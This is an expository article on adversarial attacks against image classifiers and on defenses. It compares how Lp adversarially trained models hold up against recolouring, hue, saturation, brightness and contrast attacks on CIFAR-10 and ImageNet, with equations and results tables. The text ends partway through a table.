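# How Lp-robust image classifiers fare against colour, texture and attribute attacks, and which defenses help

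## Lp bounds, adversarial training and attacks that change colour, texture or attributes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier returns the wrong label. In the best-known cases, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. For example, an attacker adds a computed pattern to a photograph of a horse, and a neural network that had classified the photograph correctly now returns "ship". Most research on defenses concerns such faint patterns. A smaller literature studies visible changes, such as recolouring a car or giving it a new surface texture, that would still leave any person calling it a car.

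Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which papers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A classifier therefore receives a CIFAR-10 image as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

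### Lp bounds

The broadest definition of an adversarial example depends on human judgment. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write f(x) for the classifier's label and O(x) for the label that people give, which may be "not labelable". An adversarial example is then any input x* that an attacker has built so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This definition is hard to use in an automated search, because a person can't label each of the thousands of candidate images the search tries.

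So researchers measure the size of the change instead of asking people to judge the altered image. They assume that a change smaller than a limit ε cannot alter what people see. The attacker starts from a test image x with a known label y, may add any change δ whose size stays under ε, and succeeds if the classifier no longer returns y.

The two most common measures of the size of an image change are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single channel value, max |δᵢ|, and the L2 size is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²). Both belong to a family of distances called Lp, so a limit on either is called an Lp bound. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity bound is 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 channel values change by at most 8 steps out of 255. L2 bounds vary between papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public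 leaderboard of robust models, uses 0.5 on CIFAR-10, while *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses 1. On ImageNet, *RobustBench* uses an L-infinity bound of 4/255.

The L∞ limit of 8/255 and the L2 limit of 1 each allow changes that the other rules out. Changing every channel of every pixel by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74, which is over the L2 limit. Changing one channel of one pixel from 0 to 255 stays within the L2 limit if nothing else changes, but it exceeds the L∞ limit.

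### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the network's output departs from the right label. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the bound permits:

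$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_k+\delta,\, y_k)$$

S is the set of permitted changes, for example all δ with an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255, and the sum runs over the n training images xₖ with their labels yₖ. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point inside S. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's 3,072 pixel values to find whether raising or lowering each one would increase the loss. It then moves each value a small step in that direction (2/255 in their CIFAR-10 runs) and brings any total change larger than 8/255 back to that limit. During training, the attack takes seven such steps per image.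 The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with the original labels.

To check whether PGD searches well enough, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many different end points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better inside the same bound, though they could not exclude a few rare points with a far higher loss. At large bounds, networks trained on a one-step attack, which takes less computation, learned to resist only that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

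The formula guarantees that if the adversarial loss is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network. On CIFAR-10 the loss is far from zero. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, so permitted changes still fooled it on nearly half of the images it had first got right. In practice, adversarial training improves measured accuracy against changes in S, but the theory guarantees nothing about changes outside S, and this limit matters for colour attacks.

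Later work has raised both numbers using a great deal of compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much compute as a normal one. Its best model trained on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, and reached 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The best robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered images, but the loss has not gone away. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, still finds a substantial loss. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity models in its collection score between 82% and 94% on unaltered images.

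### A hue rotation, worked through

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees and yellow at 60. Rotating the hue of a red pixel (200, 60, 60) by 60 degrees, while keeping saturation and brightness (the largest channel value) fixed, turns it yellow (200, 200, 60). Only the green channel changes, rising by 140, so the L-infinity size of the change is 140/255, or 0.55, while the bound allows 8/255, or 0.03. Within that bound, an attacker could rotate this pixel's hue by only about 3.4 degrees, a change hardly anyone could see.

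If all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image change in the same way, the L2 size of the perturbation is √(1,024 × (140/255)²) = 32 × 0.549, or about 17.6. The bound is 1, which is enough to rotate only three pixels.

The yellow image's distance from the original is therefore more than 17 times either bound. Since S does not contain the image, the inner maximization never covered it, and the training guarantee does not apply to it, however well the training went.

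An adversarially trained model may still classify the yellow image correctly, because the guarantee is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The model may have seen yellow trucks in training, or training against small pixel changes may have made it rely less on fine colour detail and more on shape, which would also help here. An attacker who can only rotate the hue of the whole image controls a single number, whereas an L-infinity attacker sets 3,072 numbers independently, so a change that is huge in pixel terms can still be a weak attack.

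Evidence on whether resistance to one kind of change carries over to another is mixed. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on L-infinity changes only and found that it also resisted L2 changes well. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and measured 49.0% accuracy against that attack but 4.8% against StAdv, which moves pixels slightly along a smooth flow field without changing their colours. Whether resistance carries over to recoloured or retextured images has to be tested by experiment.

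### Five ways to change a picture without changing what it shows

A semantic attack is an optimized change to an image's colour, texture or attributes that may be large in pixel terms but does not affect the label a person would give the image. The attacks researchers have tested differ considerably in how much they alter the image.

A small, smooth recolouring attack such as ReColorAdv applies one colour-mapping function to every pixel. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) contrasts this with an Lp attack, which changes the pixels (x₁, …, xₙ) to (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ), with a separate δ for each. A functional attack changes them to (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with the same f for all. Two pixels of the same red therefore become the same new red, the recolouring preserves edges and shading, and the attacker can change each value more before anyone notices.

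A global shift applies a single, often large, change in hue, saturation, brightness or contrast to the whole image. The hue rotation above is an example. A composite attack chains several such shifts and optimizes them together.

A colorization attack converts an image to grayscale and recolours it with a neural network, choosing colours that push the classifier towards a wrong label. A texture-transfer attack applies the texture of another image, so a bird might take on the weave of a basket but keep its outline. An attribute attack uses a generative model to re-render the image with one nameable property changed, such as glasses added to a face, and searches for a version that the classifier gets wrong.

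### Why people must still give the original label

A semantic attack succeeds only if people looking at the altered image would still give it the original label. If an attacker turns a lime yellow and the classifier returns "lemon", the attack has not succeeded, because a shopper would make the same mistake. Semantic attacks drop the Lp bound on the size of the change, so someone has to check that the original label still applies. Colour seldom determines the class on CIFAR-10 (a yellow truck is still a truck), but it often does for fruit, flowers or bird species.

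Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish two sets of attacks. One contains every alteration that people cannot see. The other, which they call unrestricted, contains every image that a classifier and people label differently, however visible the alteration. The yellow truck belongs only to the second set, so the right test is to ask people what the image shows, not whether two images look the same.

Small changes can also alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues took handwritten digits from MNIST and looked for small changes that would make people read a different digit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. At an L-infinity limit of 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1), their automated method changed the digit that a panel of people read in 37% of the images, and changes made by hand did so in 88%. They then tested these images on a model proven to classify 87% of test images correctly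 under any change within that limit. The model agreed with the human readers on 60% of the automated changes and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was sound, but it certified that the model's label would stay the same under changes that should have altered it.

The paper also argues that a better distance measure would not eliminate the problem. A distance is "aligned" if, for any image x, every image that people put in the same class as x is closer to x than every image they put in another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by comparing a new image with one labelled example per class, so finding one is as hard as solving the whole classification task.

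A limit of 0.4 is very loose and digits are a special case, but something similar happens on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that defeated their best model. They counted an image as valid if two of the four raters recognized the original class, or if one person recognized it with high confidence. By that rule 727 images were invalid, and some of them plainly showed an object of the wrong class. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people were on the research team, so the count is rough, but the effect seems too large to be explained by who did the labelling.

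### How to read the results

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the same percentage after a named attack at a named strength, and images the model misclassified before the attack still count as errors. Because models differ in clean accuracy, their attacked accuracies are hard to compare directly. Dividing attacked accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of clean accuracy kept, which is 52% (45.8 / 87.3) for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 79% for that of Bartoldson and colleagues. This ratio needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because a program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 picture has a clean accuracy of 10% but keeps 100% of it under any attack.

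When a study uses several attacks, average accuracy overstates the model's robustness, because a real attacker would pick whichever attack works on each image. Union accuracy is the percentage of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. The L-infinity-trained model of Laidlaw and colleagues scored between 4.8% and 54.5% against four individual attacks, but its union accuracy was 1.0%.

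Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Computing the exact figure is intractable for networks of any useful size. The standard setting is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. If the defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, each applied only to the images on which the earlier ones failed. One of the four uses no gradients.

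That last detail guards against gradient masking, in which a defense hides the gradient that an attack would follow without removing the adversarial examples. For example, rounding every pixel to a few coarse levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress, but other search methods can still find images that fool the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list five symptoms in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one; an attacker without access to the weights does better than one with it; random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient search missed; raising the bound does not raise the attack's success; and an attack with no bound, which could replace the whole picture, still fails on some images.

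Attackers can work around masked gradients. If a defense cleans the image with a step that has no usable gradient, the attacker runs that step normally in the forward pass and treats it as changing nothing in the backward pass. This works because a cleaned image closely resembles its input. If a defense is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Of nine defenses from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, seven relied on masked gradients, and these techniques broke six of them completely and the seventh in part. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not mask gradients, and its accuracy under attack was 47%, about what they had reported.

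An attack designed around a particular defense in this way is called adaptive. A robustness result deserves little weight without an adaptive attack, and even with one it needs scrutiny. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) remarks that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses it examined, although the inventors of nearly all of them had run an adaptive evaluation. Those evaluations had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

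The same mistake is easy to make when testing defenses against colour attacks. If a defense converts images to grayscale before classifying them, testing it on recoloured images made to attack a different model shows little about its robustness. An adaptive attacker would look for colour changes that alter the gray value, and these are easy to find. Under the common conversion weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green, 0.114 for blue), rotating the hue from (200, 60, 60) to (200, 200, 60) raises a pixel's gray value from 102 to 184.

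## Small smooth recolourings: Lp-trained models keep about half their accuracy or more

ReColorAdv changes colours only slightly and shifts similar colours in similar ways. Its images fall well outside the usual L-infinity bound, so the guarantee behind adversarial training does not cover them. Lp-trained models still resist the attack fairly well on CIFAR-10, where standard models lose almost all their accuracy.

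### How the attack works

Laidlaw and Feizi treat each pixel as a point in a three-dimensional colour space with coordinates from 0 to 1. Their attack uses a function f that maps each colour in this space to another.

Equal numerical steps in RGB can look very unequal, and RGB mixes brightness with hue, so Laidlaw and Feizi prefer the CIELUV colour space. Its L coordinate measures lightness, U and V describe the colour itself, and the distance between two points roughly matches the difference people see.

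The attacker stores the values of f on a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points in the colour space so that a computer can search over it. Each of the 16,384 grid points holds a new colour as three numbers. Trilinear interpolation gives colours between grid points a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding points, with nearer points counting more. The L axis has fewer grid points than the others because finer spacing sometimes let the attack turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

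Two restrictions keep the recolouring mild. First, no coordinate may move by more than 0.06 at any grid point, and since interpolation only averages the corners, no colour in between can move further either. Second, neighbouring grid points should shift in similar ways. The attack treats this second restriction as a penalty and solves

$$\min_{f}\; L_{\text{adv}}(f,x)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{g}\sum_{g'\in N(g)}\big\|(f(g)-g)-(f(g')-g')\big\|_2$$

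where g runs over the grid points, N(g) is the set of neighbours of g, and λ is 0.05. The term L_adv measures how far the classifier's score for the right class exceeds its highest score for a wrong one, and it reaches zero when the two are level. (The formula printed in the paper has the two scores the other way round, presumably by a slip.) A rough recolouring is therefore expensive but not forbidden. The penalty does real work on CIFAR-10, where an image has 1,024 pixels and the grid has 16 times as many points. Without it, the attacker could recolour many pixels almost independently.

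The attacker computes the gradient of this whole expression with respect to the 49,152 stored numbers and takes 300 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The attacker moves any coordinate that has changed by more than 0.06 back to that limit. The attack returns the version with the lowest loss.

### How large a change of 0.06 is

Multiplied by 255, the bound comes to about 15/255, but these are steps in rescaled CIELUV and can't be set directly against an RGB bound of 8/255. Laidlaw and Feizi divide L by 100, and they add 100 to U and V before dividing by 200. By that formula, 0.06 allows a change of 6 in L and of 12 in U and V. (Their text gives 3 for U and V, which does not match.)

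If L rises by 6, a mid-gray pixel with RGB values (119, 119, 119) becomes about (134, 134, 134). If U and V also rise by 12 each, it becomes about (149, 131, 118). The red channel has then moved 30 steps, which is nearly four times the L-infinity bound but far less than the 140 steps of the hue rotation from red to yellow.

Laidlaw and colleagues kept the bound of 0.06 in their later experiments on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. They also measured how visible the attack is by showing online participants an ImageNet-100 photograph and its attacked version for one second each, then asking whether the two were the same or different. Participants noticed the recolouring in 14% of pairs at a bound of 0.03, 42% at 0.06 and 75% at 0.12. They noticed L-infinity changes in 11% of pairs at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, and they called 4.1% of identical pairs different.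 ReColorAdv at its standard bound of 0.06 is therefore about as visible as an L-infinity attack at 8/255. Laidlaw and Feizi had called its changes imperceptible, which seems too strong a claim for images of this size.

### What Lp-trained models keep

The 2019 experiments used ResNet-32, a small convolutional network. ReColorAdv cut the undefended network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Seven other versions of the attack, in four colour spaces and run for 100 steps each, left an undefended network with between 2.1% and 9.3% accuracy.

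Laidlaw and Feizi then ran a recolouring attack on two models trained without recoloured images. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 kept 50.6% accuracy. A model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and attacked images, kept 59.2%. The ResNet-32 scored only 30.6% against the L-infinity attack used in its training, well below the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network, so its resistance to recolouring does not depend on exceptional robustness to pixel changes.

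The RGB version of the attack did much less harm to these two models. It can change each channel by up to 0.1, about 25 steps out of 255, which is three times the L-infinity training bound. The L-infinity-trained model kept 74.9% accuracy and the TRADES model 81.3%, about three points below its clean accuracy of 84.4%. The same attack cut the undefended network to 5.9%.

More recent tests give similar figures for L-infinity training and less consistent ones for L2 training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) attacked WideResNet-28-10 models, which are much larger than ResNet-32, at the same bound of 0.06. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

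| Test set | Study | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ReColorAdv | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and Feizi | standard | 92.2% | 3.0% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and Feizi | L-infinity | 84.8% | 50.6% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and Feizi | TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and colleagues | standard | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
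| CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and colleagues | L-infinity | 86.8% | 54.5% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and colleagues | TRADES | 84.9% | 60.6% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and colleagues | L2 | 85.0% | 53.5% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dai and colleagues | L-infinity | 85.5% | 56.3% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dai and colleagues | L2, first model | 91.2% | 44.9% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dai and colleagues | L2, second model | 91.1% | 33.7% | 37% |
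| ImageNet-100 | Laidlaw and colleagues | standard | 89.1% | 2.4% | 3% |
| ImageNet-100 | Laidlaw and colleagues | L-infinity | 81.7% | 37.5% | 46% |
| ImageNet-100 | Laidlaw and colleagues | L2 | 75.3% | 31.2% | 41% |

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity and TRADES models consistently keep 60% to 71% of their clean accuracy across three studies and several architectures. L2-trained models keep 37% to 63%. Dai and colleagues' two L2-trained models had the same architecture and training bound and nearly the same clean accuracy, yet they scored 11 points apart under recolouring. Resistance to an attack not used in training apparently varies a good deal from one training run to the next.

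All these accuracies are upper bounds. When Laidlaw and Feizi lengthened their attack from 100 to 300 steps, the L-infinity-trained model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.6% and the TRADES model's from 64.8% to 59.2%. Dai and colleagues used only 20 steps, so a longer search would probably lower their figures by a few points.

### Why the resistance carries over

Laidlaw and Feizi's explanation is that ReColorAdv and an L-infinity attack both change the values of pixels in place, whereas StAdv moves image features across pixels. Consistent with this, training on StAdv gives almost no protection against recolouring. StAdv-trained models reach 8.0% and 5.1% accuracy in the two CIFAR-10 studies and 2.9% on ImageNet-100, close to a standard model's accuracy.

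The small colour bound is probably the other reason these models keep much of their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues' L-infinity-trained model did better against ReColorAdv (54.5%) than against the L-infinity attack at 8/255 (49.0%), so the recolouring was the easier test. On ImageNet-100, where the colour bound stayed at 0.06 but the L-infinity test bound dropped to 4/255, accuracy was lower against recolouring (37.5%) than against L-infinity changes (55.7%). Participants also judged the recolouring there far more visible than the pixel changes, at 42% against 11%.

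The L2 results fit the same pattern. Dai and colleagues trained at an L2 bound of 0.5, and their models did worse under recolouring than the L2-trained model of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose bound was apparently 1, even though the 2025 attack ran for fewer steps. The architectures differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. The effect of the colour bound is clearer. On ImageNet-100, doubling it from 0.06 to 0.12 raised the attack's success rate from 30.8% to 71.1%, even against a model trained on ReColorAdv.

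Dai and colleagues offer a more formal account. Let h(x) be the vector of scores that a model gives the classes for image x, and let 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ be its expected losses under two attacks, the first loss being the larger. Let s₁(x) and s₂(x) be the greatest Euclidean distances by which the first and the second attack can move that vector. They prove that, with high probability over a random sample of n images,

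$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_1(x_i)+s_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

Here M limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and D shrinks as n grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be close. But one of the terms on the right is how far the recolouring moves the scores. The theorem alone does not show that training on pixel changes reduces that movement, so an experiment is needed to test it.

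Dai and colleagues added a penalty to Lp training for how far an attack moves the model's scores. With a strong penalty, their first L2-trained model's accuracy under ReColorAdv rose from 44.9% to 65.5% without training on recoloured images. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and training time roughly doubled, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. Penalizing movement under random Gaussian noise, which needs no attack to compute, raised the L-infinity-trained model's accuracy under ReColorAdv from 56.3% to 70.5%. It lowered clean accuracy and accuracy against the L-infinity attack by about five points each. Much of the resistance to small recolourings therefore seems to come from a general stability of the model's scores, which Lp training only partly provides.

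### Combining recolouring with other small changes

An attacker can both change an image's colours and add a pixel pattern. Laidlaw and Feizi prove, for a simplified case, that doing both can produce images that neither change can produce alone. Their case is a grayscale image with at least two pixels and values from 0 to 1. One attack may change each pixel separately by up to ε₁. The other may only multiply the whole image by a single number between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. If some pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂, applying the second attack and then the first can produce every image that either can produce alone, and at least one more.

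For example, suppose ε₁ is 0.03 (about 8/255), ε₂ is 0.1, and an image has two pixels, (0.50, 0.80). Darkening it by 10% gives (0.45, 0.72), and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives (0.48, 0.72). The pixel-by-pixel attack cannot produce this image, because the second pixel has moved by 0.08. The brightness attack cannot produce it either, because it scales both pixels by the same factor, and here the factors are 0.96 and 0.90. The brightness condition is needed because a 10% change to a pixel darker than 0.3 is smaller than 0.03, so the pixel-by-pixel attack could make it alone.

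The theorem shows only that the attacker has more images to choose from. Whether a classifier gets the extra ones wrong is an empirical matter. Laidlaw and Feizi tested it by applying several attacks to an image in sequence and optimizing all their settings together, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | L-infinity-trained model | TRADES model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 50.6% | 59.2% |
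| L-infinity, 8/255 | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| StAdv | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| ReColorAdv + L-infinity | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| ReColorAdv + StAdv | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| StAdv + L-infinity | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| All three | 2.2% | 5.7% |

The TRADES column shows that the combined attack breaks a meaningful number of images that neither attack breaks alone. ReColorAdv alone broke 25.2% of the test images, and the L-infinity attack alone broke 30.8%. Even if no image had fallen to both separate attacks, 28.4% would have survived an attacker who tried each one and kept whichever worked. The combined attack left only 22.0% correctly classified, so at least 6.4% of the test images withstood each attack alone but fell to the combination.

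The combined change can also be larger than either part, which might make the comparison unfair. Laidlaw and Feizi checked this with LPIPS, a measure of distance between images that is computed from a neural network's internal activations and tracks human judgments of similarity. Adding an L-infinity change to ReColorAdv raised this distance only a little, and sometimes lowered it, but sharply increased the error rate. They did not ask people to judge the combined images.

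Recolouring accounts for little of the fall to 5.7%. StAdv and the L-infinity attack together already reduce the TRADES model's accuracy to 8.6%, and adding ReColorAdv lowers it by less than three more points. The drop from 53.6% to 22.0% when recolouring is added to an L-infinity attack is a better measure of how much colour adds.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a wider comparison, also finds that attacks that move pixels are harder to resist than recolouring. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, none of which had trained on recolouring, against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Each model's score is its accuracy as a percentage of what a small network achieves when trained on that same attack. StAdv and a related elastic distortion, which both move pixels, were the hardest attacks to defend against. Averaged over the 20 strengths, the best model scored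 50.4 on StAdv and 38.5 on the elastic distortion. No model scored above 3.3 on its worst combination of attack and strength.

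## Large shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast: Lp-trained models can do worse than standard ones

ReColorAdv sets 49,152 numbers, each within a narrow bound. An attacker can instead set two to five for the whole image, within bounds wide enough to turn a red car blue. Lp-trained models then lose their advantage over standard ones. Both kinds of model fail almost completely under a random search over hue and saturation, and the Lp-trained models do clearly worse under a composite attack that also changes brightness and contrast.

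### A random search over hue and saturation

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) alters images in HSV, a colour space of hue, saturation (distance from grey) and value (the largest of the RGB channels). The attacker adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leaves value unchanged. Edges and shading mostly survive because they depend largely on value.

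The search needs no gradients. The attacker makes up to 1,000 tries, each with a random hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a random saturation shift between −i/1000 and i/1000, where i is the number of earlier tries. The first try changes only the hue, and the saturation range widens with each failure. The search stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, so it tends to return images with modest saturation shifts when those are enough.

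On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7% for VGG16, a standard convolutional network, and from 87.3% to 8.4% for the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training made almost no difference. VGG16 kept 6% of its clean accuracy and the L-infinity-trained network kept 10%, whereas the same kind of training preserves about 60% under ReColorAdv.

The later tries can produce strangely coloured pictures. Adding to the saturation gives colour to pixels that had none. A gray pixel (120, 120, 120) with a saturation shift of 0.5 becomes (120, 60, 60) before the hue shift, so a gray road and a white cloud take on the same tint. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people name objects by shape rather than colour. The objects in their sample images are still recognizable, but the researchers did not ask people to label the attacked images.

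### The composite attack

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, chain five changes together. Each one has a single number for the attacker to choose:

| Change | What the attacker chooses | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | an angle to add to every pixel's hue | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | a factor to multiply every pixel's saturation by | 0.7 to 1.3 |
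| Brightness | a number to add to every channel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | a factor to multiply every channel value by | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | an angle to turn the picture by | −10° to 10° |

The hue range covers the whole hue wheel. A brightness shift of 0.2 is 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the usual L-infinity bound. The saturation range is much less extreme than Hosseini and Poovendran's, and gray pixels stay gray because the attacker multiplies saturation instead of adding to it.

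For each change in turn, the attacker starts from a random number in the range and improves it with a one-dimensional version of PGD:

$$\delta_k \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\Big(\delta_k+\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(A_k(x;\delta_k),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

A_k(x; δ_k) is the image x after change k at strength δ_k, L is the loss for the correct label y, η_k is a fixed step size, and α_k and β_k are the limits on δ_k. After ten such steps, the altered image becomes the input to the next change. The attack stops early if the classifier misclassifies the image.

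The order of the changes affects the result. Adding 0.2 to a channel value of 0.3 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.65, while multiplying first gives 0.59. Five changes have 120 possible orders, and Hsiung and colleagues search them with gradients too. They keep a 5 × 5 table in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of change j at position i, and every row and column sums to 1. At each position they apply all five changes separately and blend the results using that row's weights. The final image depends smoothly on the table, so they can compute which weights to raise to increase the loss. After each update they rescale the table until its rows and columns sum to 1 again, then pick the order that fits it best. They repeat this up to five times per attack.

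A simpler version of the attack shuffles the order at random. Searching for the order instead raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

### Results on standard and Lp-trained models

Hsiung and colleagues took their Lp-trained models mostly from the top of *RobustBench*. These include models trained with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, FAT, which trains on examples that only just fool the network, and AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training in the direction that most increases the loss. Fast-AT is a form of L-infinity training that takes less compute. The last two columns give accuracy under all five changes and, in brackets, the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps.

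| Test set and architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Random order | Optimized order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | standard | 95.2% | 59.7% (63%) | 44.2% (46%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 87.0% | 31.5% (36%) | 21.3% (24%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | standard | 94.0% | 46.0% (49%) | 29.9% (32%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 84.9% | 16.6% (20%) | 8.1% (10%) |
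| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | FAT | 88.1% | 18.7% (21%) | 9.8% (11%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | AWP | 85.4% | 15.6% (18%) | 7.9% (9%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | standard | 76.1% | 31.2% (41%) | 20.6% (27%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 62.4% | 14.0% (22%) | 9.0% (14%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Fast-AT | 53.8% | 6.3% (12%) | 3.6% (7%) |

Every Lp-trained model scores below the standard model of the same architecture, and the loss of clean accuracy is far too small to explain the gap. TRADES, which resisted ReColorAdv better than plain L-infinity training, is among the worst here. Two perceptually trained ResNet-50s did no better on CIFAR-10, scoring 17.5% and 12.2% with the optimized order.

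Standard models keep their lead only when the attacker cannot change individual pixels. When Hsiung and colleagues added an L-infinity change of 8/255 to the chain of attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0% for the standard ResNet-50 and 3.7% for the L-infinity-trained one. With only hue, saturation and the pixel change in the chain, the L-infinity-trained model kept 30.8% and the standard one still had 0.0%. Giving up adversarial training therefore doesn't help someone who expects both kinds of attack.

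Models that resist pixel changes better do not necessarily do worse under colour shifts. Hsiung and colleagues ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models on *RobustBench* under AutoAttack and under their own attack, and found weak positive correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 between the rankings. With ten models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Which change does the damage

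Results for hue alone are only weak evidence that Lp training hurts. On ImageNet, the hue attack reduces accuracy to 50.9% for the standard model and 38.1% for the L-infinity-trained model. This 12.8-point gap is slightly smaller than the 13.7-point gap on unaltered images, but the standard model keeps 67% of its clean accuracy and the L-infinity-trained model keeps 61%. Some of the loss may come from classes that colour helps to define, such as Granny Smith apples.

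Hsiung and colleagues also tested each change separately. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after each change, which can differ by about a point from the loss calculated from the accuracies.

| Change | CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, standard | CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, L-infinity | CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, standard | CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, TRADES | ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | ImageNet ResNet-50, L-infinity |
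|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 14.4% | 19.3% | 19.7% | 23.0% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Saturation | 1.4% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Brightness | 3.3% | 11.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Contrast | 1.6% | 8.4% | 2.9% | 16.9% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Rotation | 8.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 19.9% |

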